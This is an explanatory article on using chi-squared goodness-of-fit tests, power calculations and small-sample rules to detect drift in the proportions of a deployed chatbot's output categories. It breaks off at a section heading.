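# Chi-squared goodness-of-fit tests as an alarm for drift in a deployed model's outputs

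## How the test turns output counts into an alarm

Pearson's chi-squared goodness-of-fit test checks whether the counts in a set of categories agree with proportions known beforehand. Geneticists have long used it to compare the offspring of a cross with Mendel's ratios. Industry uses it to check a process over time. Minitab's *Assistant Chi Square Test*, a technical paper for users of a statistics package, mentions products graded excellent, good, fair or poor, and lists among the test's uses finding out whether data still follow their past distribution. People who run an AI model after its release can check its outputs in the same way.

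Before release, a company collects a large batch of outputs from a language model, and reviewers or another program assign each output to one of a few categories. The proportions in these categories are the reference distribution. After release, the company collects a fresh batch, the monitoring sample, labels it by the same rules and counts again. The new proportions will almost never match the reference exactly, because counts vary from sample to sample even when nothing has changed. Sometimes, though, the true proportions have changed, which is called output drift, whatever the cause. The company wants an alarm that goes off when there is drift and rarely goes off otherwise.

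The running example is an invented chatbot. In testing before release, it gave a full answer 90% of the time and a partial answer 6% of the time. It refused and cited a policy in 2.5% of cases, refused and cited its own inability in 1%, and referred the user to crisis help in 0.5%. The expected count for each category is its proportion multiplied by n, the size of the monitoring sample. At n = 1,000, the expected counts are 900, 60, 25, 10 and 5.

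Suppose reviewers label 1,000 outputs from the first month and count 874, 68, 38, 14 and 6. Full answers are down by 26 and everything else is up. The test begins from a null hypothesis, which here is that the true proportions are still those of the reference distribution and the mismatch is only the luck of the draw. It then boils the whole mismatch down to one number, Pearson's statistic:

X² = the sum, over all categories, of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

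| Output category | Expected | Observed | Difference | Difference² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 900 | 874 | −26 | 0.75 |
| Partial answer | 60 | 68 | +8 | 1.07 |
| Refusal citing policy | 25 | 38 | +13 | 6.76 |
| Refusal citing inability | 10 | 14 | +4 | 1.60 |
| Referral to crisis help | 5 | 6 | +1 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10.38 |

For five categories and the usual 5% setting, the critical value is 9.488. The month's X² is 10.38, so the alarm goes off.

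The formula squares the differences before adding them because the raw differences always add up to zero. It divides each square by the expected count to put the categories on a common scale, since 13 extra outputs matter much more where the company expected 25 than where it expected 900. The division also gives less weight to categories that make up a large share of the outputs. The standard deviation of a count, roughly the size of its ordinary chance swings, is about 4.9 for policy refusals and 9.5 for full answers. Policy refusals are therefore 2.6 standard deviations too high and full answers 2.7 too low, which is about equally surprising, but policy refusals contribute 6.76 to the sum and full answers only 0.75. Each term equals the squared number of standard deviations times one minus the category's reference proportion, a factor of 0.975 for policy refusals and 0.1 for full answers.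 This weighting avoids double counting, because with n fixed, a shortfall of 26 full answers is the same event as a surplus of 26 other outputs.

### From X² to a probability

A measure of mismatch is not much use until we know how large it gets by chance. Karl Pearson (1900) worked this out in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*. He treated the deviations as correlated errors that follow a normal distribution. Equally likely combinations of errors then lie on the surface of an ellipsoid. Rescaling the axes turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, so a single distance from the centre measures how improbable the whole set of deviations is. For counts in categories, he used the variances and correlations that counts have when their total is fixed, and the squared distance simplified to the sum above.

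That squared distance follows what statisticians now call the chi-squared distribution. X² follows it only approximately. The approximation gets better as the expected counts grow, provided there is no drift. Pearson wrote the probability of exceeding a given X² as a series, and for five categories the series stops after two terms:

P = e^(−X²/2) × (1 + X²/2)

For X² = 10.38, the formula gives a p-value of 0.035 for the month. If the chatbot had not changed, about 3.5% of monthly samples would fit the reference at least this badly. Setting P = 0.05 in the same formula and solving for X² gives the critical value of 9.488.

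The formula contains none of the reference proportions. As long as all the expected counts are large, the same threshold of 9.488 therefore applies to a chatbot that spreads its outputs evenly over five categories and to one that gives full answers nine times in ten. The threshold does depend on the number of categories, which determines the degrees of freedom. Ronald Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) explained these as the number of classes that one could fill in arbitrarily. Reviewers who know n and any four of the chatbot's counts can find the fifth by subtraction, so there are four degrees of freedom. *On a Distribution Yielding the Error Functions of Several Well Known Statistics*, Fisher's paper for a 1924 mathematical congress in Toronto, noted that the mean of the chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom. An unchanged chatbot will therefore produce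 an X² of about 4 on average, so a reading of 4 or 5 is unremarkable.

The critical value rises with the number of categories, from 16.919 for ten to 30.144 for twenty. Pearson warned that with a very great number of groups the test becomes "illusory", because almost any X² would then be unremarkable. He thought that in practice the number would rarely exceed 30 and would often be no more than 12. This gives a team some reason not to split refusals into forty categories.

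Pearson used the correct degrees of freedom when the reference was known in advance, but not in nearly all other cases. He argued that his table still applied when the expected counts came from the sample itself, because the resulting error was too small to matter. Stigler (2008), in *Karl Pearson's Theoretical Errors and the Advances They Inspired*, describes how the mistake was found. Major Greenwood and Udny Yule noticed in 1915 that the test gave answers inconsistent with a direct comparison of two proportions, but they could not explain why. Fisher identified the cause in 1922 for contingency tables (cross-tabulations of two classifications) and in 1924 for the general case. The error was large; for a three-by-three table, Pearson would have used eight degrees of freedom instead of the correct four.

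If the company used the monitoring sample's own proportions as its reference, every difference would be zero and so would X², whatever the chatbot had done. More generally, each quantity estimated from the data leaves the counts less freedom to differ from the reference. Fisher (1922) introduced the correction for this in *On the Interpretation of χ2 from Contingency Tables*. The correction left Pearson's result unchanged when the only restriction on the deviations is that they sum to zero, as with the chatbot and a known reference. Yates, in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*, later called the new rule a "vital modification" and reported that, with it, almost everyone accepted the test for large counts.

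### Setting the alarm

The 5% level is a choice. Fisher recommended it in his 1925 book: "We shall not often be astray if we draw a conventional line at .05". In monitoring, 5% is the test's nominal level, the rate of false alarms it is supposed to have. A false alarm is a signal of drift when there is no drift, so an unchanged chatbot should set one off in about one check out of twenty. The actual rate may be different, because counts move in whole steps and the chi-squared distribution is a smooth approximation to them. Lowering the nominal level to 1% raises the critical value to 13.277, so the month's 10.38 would not set off an alarm. It also lowers the test's power, which is the probability that it signals a given real shift and depends on n and the shift.

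A cut-off also means that a small change in the counts can decide whether the alarm goes off. If the reviewers had labelled two of the 38 policy refusals as full answers, X² would have been 8.35 and the p-value 0.08, with no alarm. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, warns against treating such a threshold as the border between true and false, but accepts that practical decisions often require a yes or a no. An alarm is used for such a decision, since somebody either looks into the month's outputs or does not. It would still be sensible to record X² and the counts as well as whether the alarm went off.

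Only large values of X² signal drift, but very small ones are also worth checking. Fisher saw reports of P above 0.999, a fit so close that chance would produce it once in a thousand trials, and found that most came from inaccurate formulae. If a monitoring team's X² stays near zero month after month, there is probably a fault in its counting.

The nominal level describes the test's false-alarm rate only if the company keeps its categories fixed. Each output must belong to exactly one category, and the definitions must be the same before and after release. The company must also choose them before anyone looks at the monitoring sample. If reviewers notice an odd cluster of refusals and create a new category for it, they have chosen the comparison because it looked striking, and the p-value is no longer valid. Wasserstein and Lazar make the same complaint about researchers who run many analyses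 and report only the significant ones.

The outputs must also be independent, meaning that the label of one gives no hint about the label of another. Ten refusals in one conversation with a persistent user are not ten separate pieces of evidence, but the formula counts them as ten. The test also assumes that the reference is known exactly, though in practice the chatbot's 2.5% would come from a finite batch of test outputs and have sampling error. And the expected counts must be large enough for the approximation to work. Fisher wanted at least 5 in every class, and the OpenStax textbook chapter *11.3 Goodness-of-Fit Test* still teaches that rule of thumb. At n = 1,000, the expected count for crisis referrals only just meets it.

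### What an alarm means

When the alarm goes off, the company has evidence that either the proportions now differ from the reference or one of the assumptions has failed. Wasserstein and Lazar include the second possibility in their account of what a small p-value can indicate.

The company has not learned why the counts changed. The developer may have updated the model. Users may be asking the same model for different things, perhaps because a news story has sent more people to it with requests that the policy forbids. Or a new reviewer may read "refusal citing policy" more broadly than the last one did. The company also has not learned whether the change is bad. The thirteen extra policy refusals might have turned away dangerous requests or ordinary ones that deserved an answer. The statistic does not show whether policy refusals rose or fell, because the formula squares the differences.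 A count of 12 would have contributed the same 6.76 as 38 did.

Finding the cause takes knowledge from outside the test. In his 1925 book, Fisher tested a cross of primulas whose offspring should have fallen into four classes in the ratio 9:3:3:1. X² was 10.87 on three degrees of freedom, with P between 0.01 and 0.02, so the counts did not fit the ratio. Fisher then tried a second hypothesis, drawn from biology, that plants with crimped leaves survive less well than plants with flat ones. He estimated the difference from the data, which used one degree of freedom, and found P above 0.2. The misfit was in the proportion of flat to crimped leaves. For the chatbot, the last column of the table at least suggests where to start reading, since policy refusals account for about two thirds of X².

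X² and its p-value are also poor guides to the size of a change. Pearson's first worked example used 26,306 casts of twelve dice, recorded by the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon. He sorted the casts by how many of the twelve dice showed a five or a six and got X² = 43.87 over 13 groups, odds of 62,499 to 1 against such a mismatch from fair dice. Yet fives and sixes had come up 33.77% of the time instead of 33.33%, a bias of less than half a percentage point. The number of throws was large enough to make even this small bias strong evidence against fair dice. If the company had labelled only 500 outputs and found the same proportions as before (437, 34, 19, 7 and 3), X² would have been 5.19 and the p-value 0.27, so the test would not have raised an alarm even though the observed drift was just as large.

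The lack of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the outputs haven't drifted. As Stark (2016) points out, a large p-value means that the explanation being tested accounts adequately for the data, but that explanation may still be wrong. Suppose the chatbot stopped referring anyone to crisis help, and the five users in a thousand who would have been referred got an ordinary full answer instead. The counts would be 905, 60, 25, 10 and 0. The missing referrals add 5.00 to X² and the extra full answers add 0.03. The total of 5.03 is a little above the average for an unchanged chatbot and well below the alarm threshold of 9.488.

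## What large-sample theory says about detectable shifts

If the chatbot stopped referring anyone to crisis help, X² would probably stay below the threshold in a sample of 1,000 outputs. Statisticians can estimate how many outputs the company would need to detect this or any other change. The estimate builds on the argument for why X² follows a chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed.

### Why X² approaches the chi-squared distribution

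*Seven proofs of the Pearson Chi-squared independence test and its graphical interpretation* (Benhamou and Melot, 2018) derives the result in seven ways, several of them geometric. Dividing the difference between each category's observed and expected counts by the square root of its expected count gives five numbers whose squares add up to X². If we treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, X² is the point's squared distance from the origin.

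Each monitoring sample gives one point, and many samples from an unchanged chatbot would give a cloud of points centred on the origin. Each category's count is a sum of n independent terms, one per output, equal to 1 if the output belongs to the category and 0 otherwise, so by the central limit theorem the cloud approaches a joint normal distribution as n grows. The coordinates are correlated because an output in one category cannot also be in another.

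Because n is fixed, the five differences always add up to zero. This confines the cloud to a flat four-dimensional space through the origin, just as fixing the sum of two numbers confines a point in a plane to a line. Within that space the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If we rotate the axes so that four of them lie in the space, the point has four independent standard normal coordinates and a fifth that is always zero. Rotation doesn't change distances, so X² is a sum of four independent squared standard normal variables, which by definition has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The reference proportions affect only the tilt of the space, so the same threshold works for very different chatbots.

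### When the proportions have changed

Suppose the true proportions are now q instead of the reference proportions p. The centre of the cloud moves away from the origin, and its squared distance from the origin is

λ = n × the sum, over all categories, of (q − p)² ÷ p

Statisticians call λ the noncentrality. If the cloud keeps its round shape, X² follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent normal variables with variance 1 and means that are not all zero. λ is the sum of the squared means. With four degrees of freedom, X² now has mean 4 + λ instead of 4, and variance 8 + 4λ. Because the cloud is round, power depends only on how far it has moved, not in which direction.

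Cohen (1988), in *Chi-Square Tests for Goodness of Fit and Contingency Tables*, separated the size of the shift from the size of the sample. He defined the effect size w as the square root of the sum above without the n, so that λ = n × w². His tables give the sample size needed for each combination of w, power, nominal level and degrees of freedom. For w = 0.10, four degrees of freedom, the 5% level and 80% power, the sample size is 1,194, so λ must be 11.94. With the other settings unchanged, the company can find the sample size for any other shift by dividing 11.94 by w².

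Suppose policy refusals double from 2.5% to 5% and full answers fall from 90% to 87.5%. Then

w² = 0.025² ÷ 0.025 + 0.025² ÷ 0.9 = 0.0257

and n = 11.94 ÷ 0.0257, or about 465 outputs. If crisis referrals vanish and full answers replace them, w² is 0.00503 and n is about 2,375. If policy refusals creep up from 2.5% to 2.6%, again at the expense of full answers, w² is only 0.0000411 and n is about 290,000. The last shift is one twenty-fifth the size of the first, so it takes 625 times as many outputs. The table adds the sample sizes for 50% and 90% power, also from Cohen's tables.

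| Drift, with full answers making up the difference | w | n for 50% power | n for 80% power | n for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy refusals from 2.5% to 5% | 0.160 | 250 | 465 | 599 |
| Crisis referrals from 0.5% to 0% | 0.071 | 1,277 | 2,375 | 3,063 |
| Policy refusals from 2.5% to 2.6% | 0.0064 | 156,000 | 290,000 | 375,000 |

A stricter alarm costs more. At the 1% level, the company would need about 641 outputs for an 80% chance of noticing the doubling.

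Cohen offered 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 as conventional values for a small, medium and large w, but advised readers not to take them too literally. On that scale, losing every crisis referral would be less than a small effect. It is safer to write down the proportions that would worry the company and calculate w from them, as Cohen also recommended.

### How far to trust the sample sizes

The noncentral distribution is exact only in a limit where the drift shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n as the sample size n grows. *Local Power Approximations* (Wellner, 2008) describes two ways to take this limit. Wellner keeps the reference fixed and lets the true proportions approach it, while Thomas Ferguson keeps the true proportions fixed and lets the reference approach them. Ferguson's formula for λ divides by the true proportions. The two versions agree when the drift is tiny, but for a doubling of policy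 refusals, dividing by the true proportions would raise the required sample from 465 outputs to about 904.

*On the asymptotic distributions of some test statistics for two-way contingency tables* (2024) traces this kind of calculation to Cochran's *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952), which suggested it because the power was hard to derive directly. The 2024 paper calls the method suboptimal for practical calculations with a fixed alternative, meaning a drift of a definite size, and uses a normal approximation for X² instead.

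A fixed drift changes the variance of the counts as well as their means. When policy refusals double, the variance of their count nearly doubles too. With the new variance, the calculated power at 465 outputs is about 73% instead of 80%, and the company would need around 560 outputs to reach 80%. In a simulation study of four tests, Naud also found that the noncentral formula could overstate power, even when the sample was large enough for an accurate false-alarm rate. The problem was less serious for goodness-of-fit tests than for tests of independence.

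For the vanished crisis referrals, the formula is too pessimistic at 80% power. If the chatbot has stopped making them, their count is zero in every sample, which always adds 0.005 × n to X². With 1,898 or more outputs, this term alone exceeds 9.488, so the alarm is certain. About 1,690 outputs are enough for 80% power. With smaller samples, the formula is too optimistic again. At 1,000 outputs, it gives a power of 40%, but the true power is about 22%.

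For the rise from 2.5% to 2.6%, the variance hardly changes, so the figure of 290,000 needs no such correction. The formula is therefore most accurate for small shifts in large samples. For larger shifts, it is good enough for a first plan, provided the expected counts are large enough for the approximation.

### What it costs to watch everything at once

If the company cares only about policy refusals, it can merge the other four categories into one. The test then has one degree of freedom and a critical value of 3.841. Cohen's table gives λ = 7.85 for 80% power, and w² for the doubling is 0.0256, almost the same as before. The company then needs about 306 outputs instead of 465 by the noncentral formula, or about 383 instead of 560 with the corrected variance.

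The unfocused test needs about 50% more outputs because its other three degrees of freedom add chance variation but almost no signal, and the threshold has to allow for that variation. A company that worries only about increases can reduce the number further with a one-sided test, which ignores decreases and needs about 241 outputs by the same formula.

The focused test makes this saving but cannot detect a change that leaves the share of policy refusals the same. If the model gave full answers in place of all its crisis referrals, that share would stay at 2.5%, and the test would go off only at its 5% false-alarm rate, however many outputs the company labelled. The full test protects better against changes that nobody has thought of.

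A company can also use the full test to look for a specific shift by splitting chi-squared into components, which Cochran listed among the supplements to the ordinary test. This works because, as Benhamou and Melot prove, when two categories merge, X² splits into the X² for the merged table and another squared variable, which is independent of the rest in large samples.

For the month in the running example, X² was 10.38 on four degrees of freedom. The comparison of policy refusals with everything else accounts for 6.93 of it, on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.008. The remaining 3.44 comes from the mismatch among the other four categories, on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.33. So policy refusals appear to account for the whole shift. However, the p-value of 0.008 is valid only if the company picked out policy refusals before it saw the counts. If it runs several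 focused tests each month, it needs a stricter significance level for each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

### How many categories to use

More categories raise the threshold, so the noncentrality must also rise to keep the same power. Cohen's tables give the following sample sizes for w = 0.10 at the 5% level and 80% power. The last column applies the same noncentralities to the doubling of policy refusals, assuming the extra categories come from splitting outputs unrelated to the drift.

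| Categories | Degrees of freedom | n for w = 0.10 | n for the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 785 | 306 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,194 | 465 |
| 11 | 10 | 1,624 | 632 |
| 21 | 20 | 2,096 | 816 |

The sample needed to detect a shift of a given size grows fairly slowly with the number of categories. Going from five categories to twenty-one increases it by about three quarters, although the degrees of freedom increase fivefold.

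Splitting a category can also increase w and never reduces it. Suppose the 2.5% of outputs that are policy refusals consists of 1% on medical requests and 1.5% on everything else. An update then doubles medical refusals to 2%, reduces full answers by one percentage point, and leaves all other categories unchanged. With five categories, policy refusals rise from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the company needs about 2,904 outputs for 80% power. With six, medical refusals have their own category, and about 1,269 outputs are enough. But if the same one-point rise is spread proportionally over both kinds of refusal, the split does not change w, and the company needs 3,121 outputs instead of 2,904.

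In this example, splitting a category reduces the labelling needed by more than half if the split is useful and adds about 7% if it isn't. The benefit is greatest when subcategories move in opposite directions. If medical refusals rose by half a point and the other policy refusals fell by half a point, the merged category would not change, and the five-category test could not detect the shift.

Most large-sample theory on detectable shifts concerns continuous measurements, where the analyst chooses how many classes to divide the scale into. Quine and Robinson (1985), in *Efficiencies of Chi-Square and Likelihood Ratio Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, let the number of classes grow with the number of observations and concluded that it should not be very large if the possible departures from the reference distribution are suitably restricted. Morales, Pardo and Vajda (2005), in *On the Optimal Number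 of Classes in the Pearson Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, considered departures that mix the reference distribution with a fixed alternative whose share shrinks as the sample grows. They found conditions under which the number of classes should stay fixed, and others under which it should increase without limit.

No single number of categories is therefore best for every kind of drift. Unlike slices of a scale, output categories have meanings, and a team usually has some idea of what might change. Splitting a category makes sense only when its parts could plausibly move separately. Each split also lowers the expected counts, which may matter more than the slightly higher threshold.

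### When the sample is too large

If the company labels outputs with a program, it may easily collect 290,000 of them. A test on that many would have an 80% chance of raising an alarm if one more user in a thousand received a policy refusal, a change that hardly anybody would want an urgent alert about.

The mix of requests that users send always changes a little from one period to the next, so the true proportions will nearly always differ slightly from the reference. For a fixed difference, λ grows in proportion to n while the critical value stays at 9.488, so with enough outputs an alarm is practically certain. The statistician Joseph Berkson complained in 1938 that chi-squared tests on very large samples, of around 200,000 observations, would always reject a normal curve fitted to real data. He argued that a test "is no test at all" if we know in advance what a large sample will show.

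Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, give an example with blood pressure readings from 1,239 women. A plot of the data followed the normal curve closely except in the tails, and they thought many statisticians would be happy to use the normal model. The chi-squared test still rejected normality, with a p-value of 0.0000 to four decimal places.

The test correctly detects that the proportions have changed. But the company usually wants to know whether they have changed enough to matter, and for that it needs an estimate of the size of the change, with an interval to show how uncertain the estimate is.

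The noncentral distribution gives an interval for w. Its upper limit is the value of w at which an X² as small as the observed one, or smaller, would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the value at which an X² as large or larger would be that rare. Real Statistics, a website on statistics in spreadsheets, gives an example with 500 observations, four degrees of freedom and X² = 30, where the estimate of w is 0.24 and the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.32. For the chatbot's month, the estimate is 0.10 and the interval runs from 0 to about 0.15. The interval includes zero even though the alarm went off, because the month's p-value of 0.035 is above the 2.5% that the interval leaves at each end. The estimate is also too high on average, since even an unchanged chatbot would produce an X² of about 4.

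Few people have an intuition for w, so an interval for the proportion itself is more useful. The month's 38 policy refusals in 1,000 outputs give a 95% interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%, against a reference of 2.5%. The rate may have risen slightly or may have doubled, and the company needs more outputs to tell which. If it reports an interval for each of the five categories, the intervals should be somewhat wider, because there are more chances for one to miss the true proportion.

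Lindsay and Liu propose a different measure of fit, the model credibility index, which is the sample size at which a test would reject the model half of the time. It was 240 for the chi-squared test on the blood pressure data. For the chatbot, the index is given in the 50% power column of the table of drifts above, and is 250 for the doubling of policy refusals and 156,000 for the creep to 2.6%. Unlike a p-value, the index does not depend on how many outputs the company has labelled, though estimating it well takes a sample much larger than the index.

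If the company still wants an alarm, it can test against a tolerated difference, so that the alarm goes off only if the drift is convincingly larger than an amount the company has agreed to accept. Lindsay and Liu relate that Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this for the chi-squared test in 1954, with a tolerance zone around the null hypothesis. The critical value then comes from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, with λ set to its value at the edge of the zone.

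Suppose the company accepts any drift with a w no larger than that of a rise in policy refusals from 2.5% to 3%, with an equal fall in the share of full answers. The largest accepted w is then about 0.032. At n = 1,000, the critical value rises from 9.488 to about 11.8, so the month's X² of 10.38 would no longer set off the alarm. At n = 290,000, the critical value rises to about 360. With that sample size, a rise in refusals to 2.6% would produce an X² of about 16 and not set off the alarm, while a doubling to 5% would produce an X² above 7,000 and set it off.

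The hard part is choosing the tolerance. Hodges and Lehmann gave no detailed advice and compared it to choosing the alternative in a power calculation. A single tolerated w can also have unintended consequences. The value of 0.032 would let crisis referrals fall from 0.5% to below 0.3%, a loss of nearly half. The company could give crisis referrals a larger weight, which Hodges and Lehmann's distance allows, or set a separate tolerance for them.

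## Exact calculations and simulations with few expected outputs

The thresholds and sample sizes so far come from the chi-squared distribution, which X² follows only when every expected count is large. For small samples, a team can instead calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. They list every set of counts that the sample could produce, work out the probability of each under the reference distribution, and add up the probabilities of those that would set off the alarm.

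With five categories and ten outputs, there are 1,001 possible sets of counts. With 1,000 outputs there are about 42 billion, so researchers often simulate instead of including every set in an exact calculation. They draw thousands of samples from the reference distribution and count how many have a chi-squared statistic above the critical value. If the true rate of false alarms is 5%, a simulation of 10,000 samples will usually give a figure between 4.6% and 5.4%.

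### One rare type of refusal

Suppose a company watches a single type of refusal, which made up 2% of outputs before release, and merges everything else into a second category. It labels 50 outputs. The expected counts are 1 and 49, so if x of the outputs are refusals of this type,

X² = (x − 1)² ÷ 1 + (x − 1)² ÷ 49 = 1.02 × (x − 1)²

The 5% critical value for one degree of freedom is 3.841. Two refusals give an X² of 1.02 and three give 4.08, so the alarm goes off at three or more. If nothing has changed, the probabilities of zero, one and two refusals are 36.4%, 37.2% and 18.6%, which leaves an actual false-alarm rate of 7.8% instead of 5%. If the true proportion rises to 6%, the test has a power of 58%.

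Moving the cut-off would not give a false-alarm rate of 5% either, because it can only move by whole refusals. An alarm at four or more refusals has a false-alarm rate of 1.8% and only 35% power to detect the rise to 6%.

Labelling more outputs can make the test less sensitive. With 51 outputs, three refusals set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate is 8.2% and the power is 60%. With 52 outputs, three refusals give an X² of 3.77, just below the alarm threshold, so it takes four refusals to set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate drops to 2.0% and the power to 38%.

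The test also cannot detect a decrease in this type of refusal with samples of 50. Even if these refusals stopped completely, X² would be only 1.02 in every sample.

### Rules for the smallest expected count

Few teams do exact calculations by hand, so most require a minimum expected count, usually Fisher's "at least 5". *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025), a paper on fast exact calculation, still describes this rule as widely accepted, but several statisticians have proposed looser ones.

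The best-known rule for small expected counts comes from William Cochran's 1954 paper on contingency tables with more than one degree of freedom. At least 80% of the expected counts should be 5 or more, and none should be below 1. In his 1952 review of the test, Cochran had said he would tolerate an exact probability between 4% and 6% at a nominal level of 5%, and between 0.7% and 1.5% at a nominal level of 1%. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, point out that he gave no basis for the rule in either paper.

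*The Minimum Expectation in X² Goodness of Fit Tests* (Yarnold, 1970) replaced the fixed minimum with one that rises with the proportion of sparse categories, those with expected counts below 5. If r of the s categories are sparse, the smallest expected count may be as low as 5r/s. With one sparse category out of five, the minimum is 1, the same as Cochran's. With two out of five, which Cochran's rule would not allow, it is 2. If all the categories are sparse, the minimum is 5 and every expected count is below it, so the rule rejects the sample.

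For the most uneven proportions they studied, Roscoe and Byars (1971) recommended an average expected count (n divided by the number of categories) of at least 2 for a test at the 5% level and at least 4 at the 1% level.

Minitab based its own rule on simulations of goodness-of-fit tests with three to six categories. Its statisticians ran 10,000 tests at the 5% level for each condition and accepted an actual false-alarm rate between 3% and 7%, a wider range than Cochran's. They found that the smallest expected count could be as low as 1.25 if no more than half of the expected counts were small, which they defined as 5 or less, and 2.5 otherwise. Minitab's users now get essentially this advice on a help page, Minitab's *Are the results of my chi-square test invalid?*

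For the running example, with reference proportions of 90%, 6%, 2.5%, 1% and 0.5%, these rules lead to very different minimum samples.

| Rule | Requirement | Smallest n for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | Every expected count is 5 or more | 1,000 |
| Cochran | 80% of expected counts are 5 or more, none below 1 | 500 |
| Yarnold | Smallest expected count is at least 5r/s | 400 |
| Minitab | Smallest is at least 1.25, or 2.5 if most are small | 250 |
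| Roscoe and Byars | Average is at least 2, for the 5% level | 10 |

The last figure is easy to check because ten outputs allow only 1,001 sets of counts. The actual false-alarm rate is 11.7%, more than twice the nominal level. A single crisis referral among the ten outputs sets off the alarm, because the expected count for that category is only 0.05. The average expected count is 2, but almost all of that comes from the full answers, and three of the five expected counts are 0.25 or less.

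### How well Cochran's rule holds

Kroonenberg and Verbeek tested Cochran's rule by exact calculation on 1.3 million contingency tables that satisfied it. For each table, they found every other table with the same row and column totals, then calculated the probability that X² would exceed the 5% critical value if the rows and columns were independent. They covered all 2×3 tables with up to 125 observations and all 2×4, 2×5 and 3×3 tables with up to 72.

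The rule did well for the 2×4 and 2×5 tables, where Cochran's range of 4% to 6% was about right, and even better for the 3×3 tables. It did worse for the 2×3 tables, which have two degrees of freedom. Their exact probabilities often fell outside Cochran's range, though only 73 of about a million fell outside the wider range of 3% to 7%. Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend an exact test for these tables.

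The number of observations made little difference. Most of the problems came from tables with equal or proportional margins, where many arrangements of the counts give the same X². X² therefore takes few distinct values, and the false-alarm rate jumps when one of them crosses the critical value. Kroonenberg and Verbeek give an example with 12 patients, where X² is 6.0 and the critical value is 5.991. The chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of 0.0498, but the exact p-value is 0.12.

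Results were much less reliable for tables with one degree of freedom, which Cochran did not intend the rule to cover. In 2×2 tables with 32 observations and equal column totals, the actual false-alarm rate was 3.2% for row totals of 15 and 17, 7.3% for 14 and 18, and 2.9% for 13 and 19. The rate jumps in the same way between 51 and 52 outputs in the refusal example.

These calculations are only indirect evidence about a goodness-of-fit test. They hold the observed row and column totals fixed, while in the chatbot's monitoring sample only the overall total is fixed. More importantly, the expected counts in a contingency table come from the data. Suppose two months of equal size contain one output of a very rare type between them. The expected count for that type is then one half in each month, and the output adds exactly 1 to X², whichever month it falls in. In a goodness-of-fit test, the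 expected count comes from the reference and may be far smaller than one half, so the same output can add 50 or more.

The same difference limits the evidence from Agresti and Yang (1987), in *An empirical investigation of some effects of sparseness in contingency tables*. They simulated 5,000 tables for each of several sizes, with 50 or 100 observations per table. When the rows and columns were independent, the false-alarm rate of Pearson's test stayed between 4.3% and 5.5% in all cases but one. It fell to 3.6% when 50 observations were spread over a 10×10 table, so sparseness made false alarms less frequent.

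The effect on power was larger. Agresti and Yang also simulated a weak association, with an underlying correlation of 0.2. With 50 observations, the test detected it 13.1% of the time in a 2×3 table but only 5.4% of the time in a 10×10 table. A test with an acceptable false-alarm rate may therefore still be nearly useless for detecting a weak association.

### Equal and unequal proportions

*An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials* (Koehler and Larntz, 1978) provides more direct evidence. A multinomial is the distribution of counts over several categories when the total and the proportions are fixed, as they are for the chatbot if nothing has changed. Koehler and Larntz simulated tests with 3, 4, 10, 40, 100, 400 and 1,000 categories, with sample sizes chosen to make the average expected count close to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 or 5. For each combination,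 they drew 2,500 samples from each of nine reference distributions, but they left out some of the largest cases because of the cost of computing.

When all the categories had equal proportions, Koehler and Larntz found the chi-squared distribution reasonably accurate at the 5% and 1% levels with at least three categories, at least 10 outputs, and n² divided by the number of categories at least 10, where n is the number of outputs. These conditions allow expected counts as low as 1 per category with 10 categories (10 outputs) and 0.25 with 160 categories (40 outputs).

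The condition on n² makes sense because, with equal proportions, X² depends only on how many pairs of outputs fall in the same category. If n² divided by the number of categories is 10, a sample will contain about five such pairs on average. With far fewer, many samples would have none, and X² would take its lowest possible value in those samples.

The test could produce far too many false alarms when the proportions were unequal. It did so for one of the nine reference distributions, in which a single category had 90% of the probability and all the categories, including that one, shared the remaining 10% equally. This resembles a chatbot that nearly always gives a full answer. The test also produced too many false alarms, though not quite as many, when half of the probability was concentrated in two categories. When only 10% was concentrated in two categories, the chi-squared distribution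 was reasonably accurate.

One of the smaller cases has ten categories and ten outputs, so the average expected count is 1. By exact calculation, the actual false-alarm rate at the 5% level is 3.9% if the proportions are equal. The rate rises to 22.5% if one category has an expected share of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, because the alarm then goes off whenever two or more of the ten outputs fall outside the main category.

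With few categories, Koehler and Larntz's simulated rates can make the test look somewhat more prone to false alarms than it is. They subtracted the chi-squared mean from X², divided by the chi-squared standard deviation, and compared the result with a cut-off from the normal distribution. With ten categories, this is equivalent to raising an alarm at 16.0 instead of at the chi-squared cut-off of 16.9. The lower cut-off would raise the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 7.1% for the equal proportions above, but would leave it at 22.5% for the skewed case.

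Koehler and Larntz concluded that no rule based only on the average expected count can work for all unequal proportions, and a later simulation supports them. *Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) used 100 categories and 400 outputs, an average expected count of 4, which would satisfy Roscoe and Byars's rule even at the 1% level. The 5% critical value is 123.22, but the paper found that for some skewed distributions, the value X² exceeded in 5% of samples was far higher.

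Small samples can also make the chi-squared approximation inaccurate when the proportions are only moderately uneven. In the simulations in *Improving Accuracy of Goodness-of-fit Test* (2014), the chi-squared curve clearly differed from the test statistic's simulated distribution for 15 outputs in 15 categories with proportions between 2.8% and 11.6%.

### Why rare categories make X² so variable

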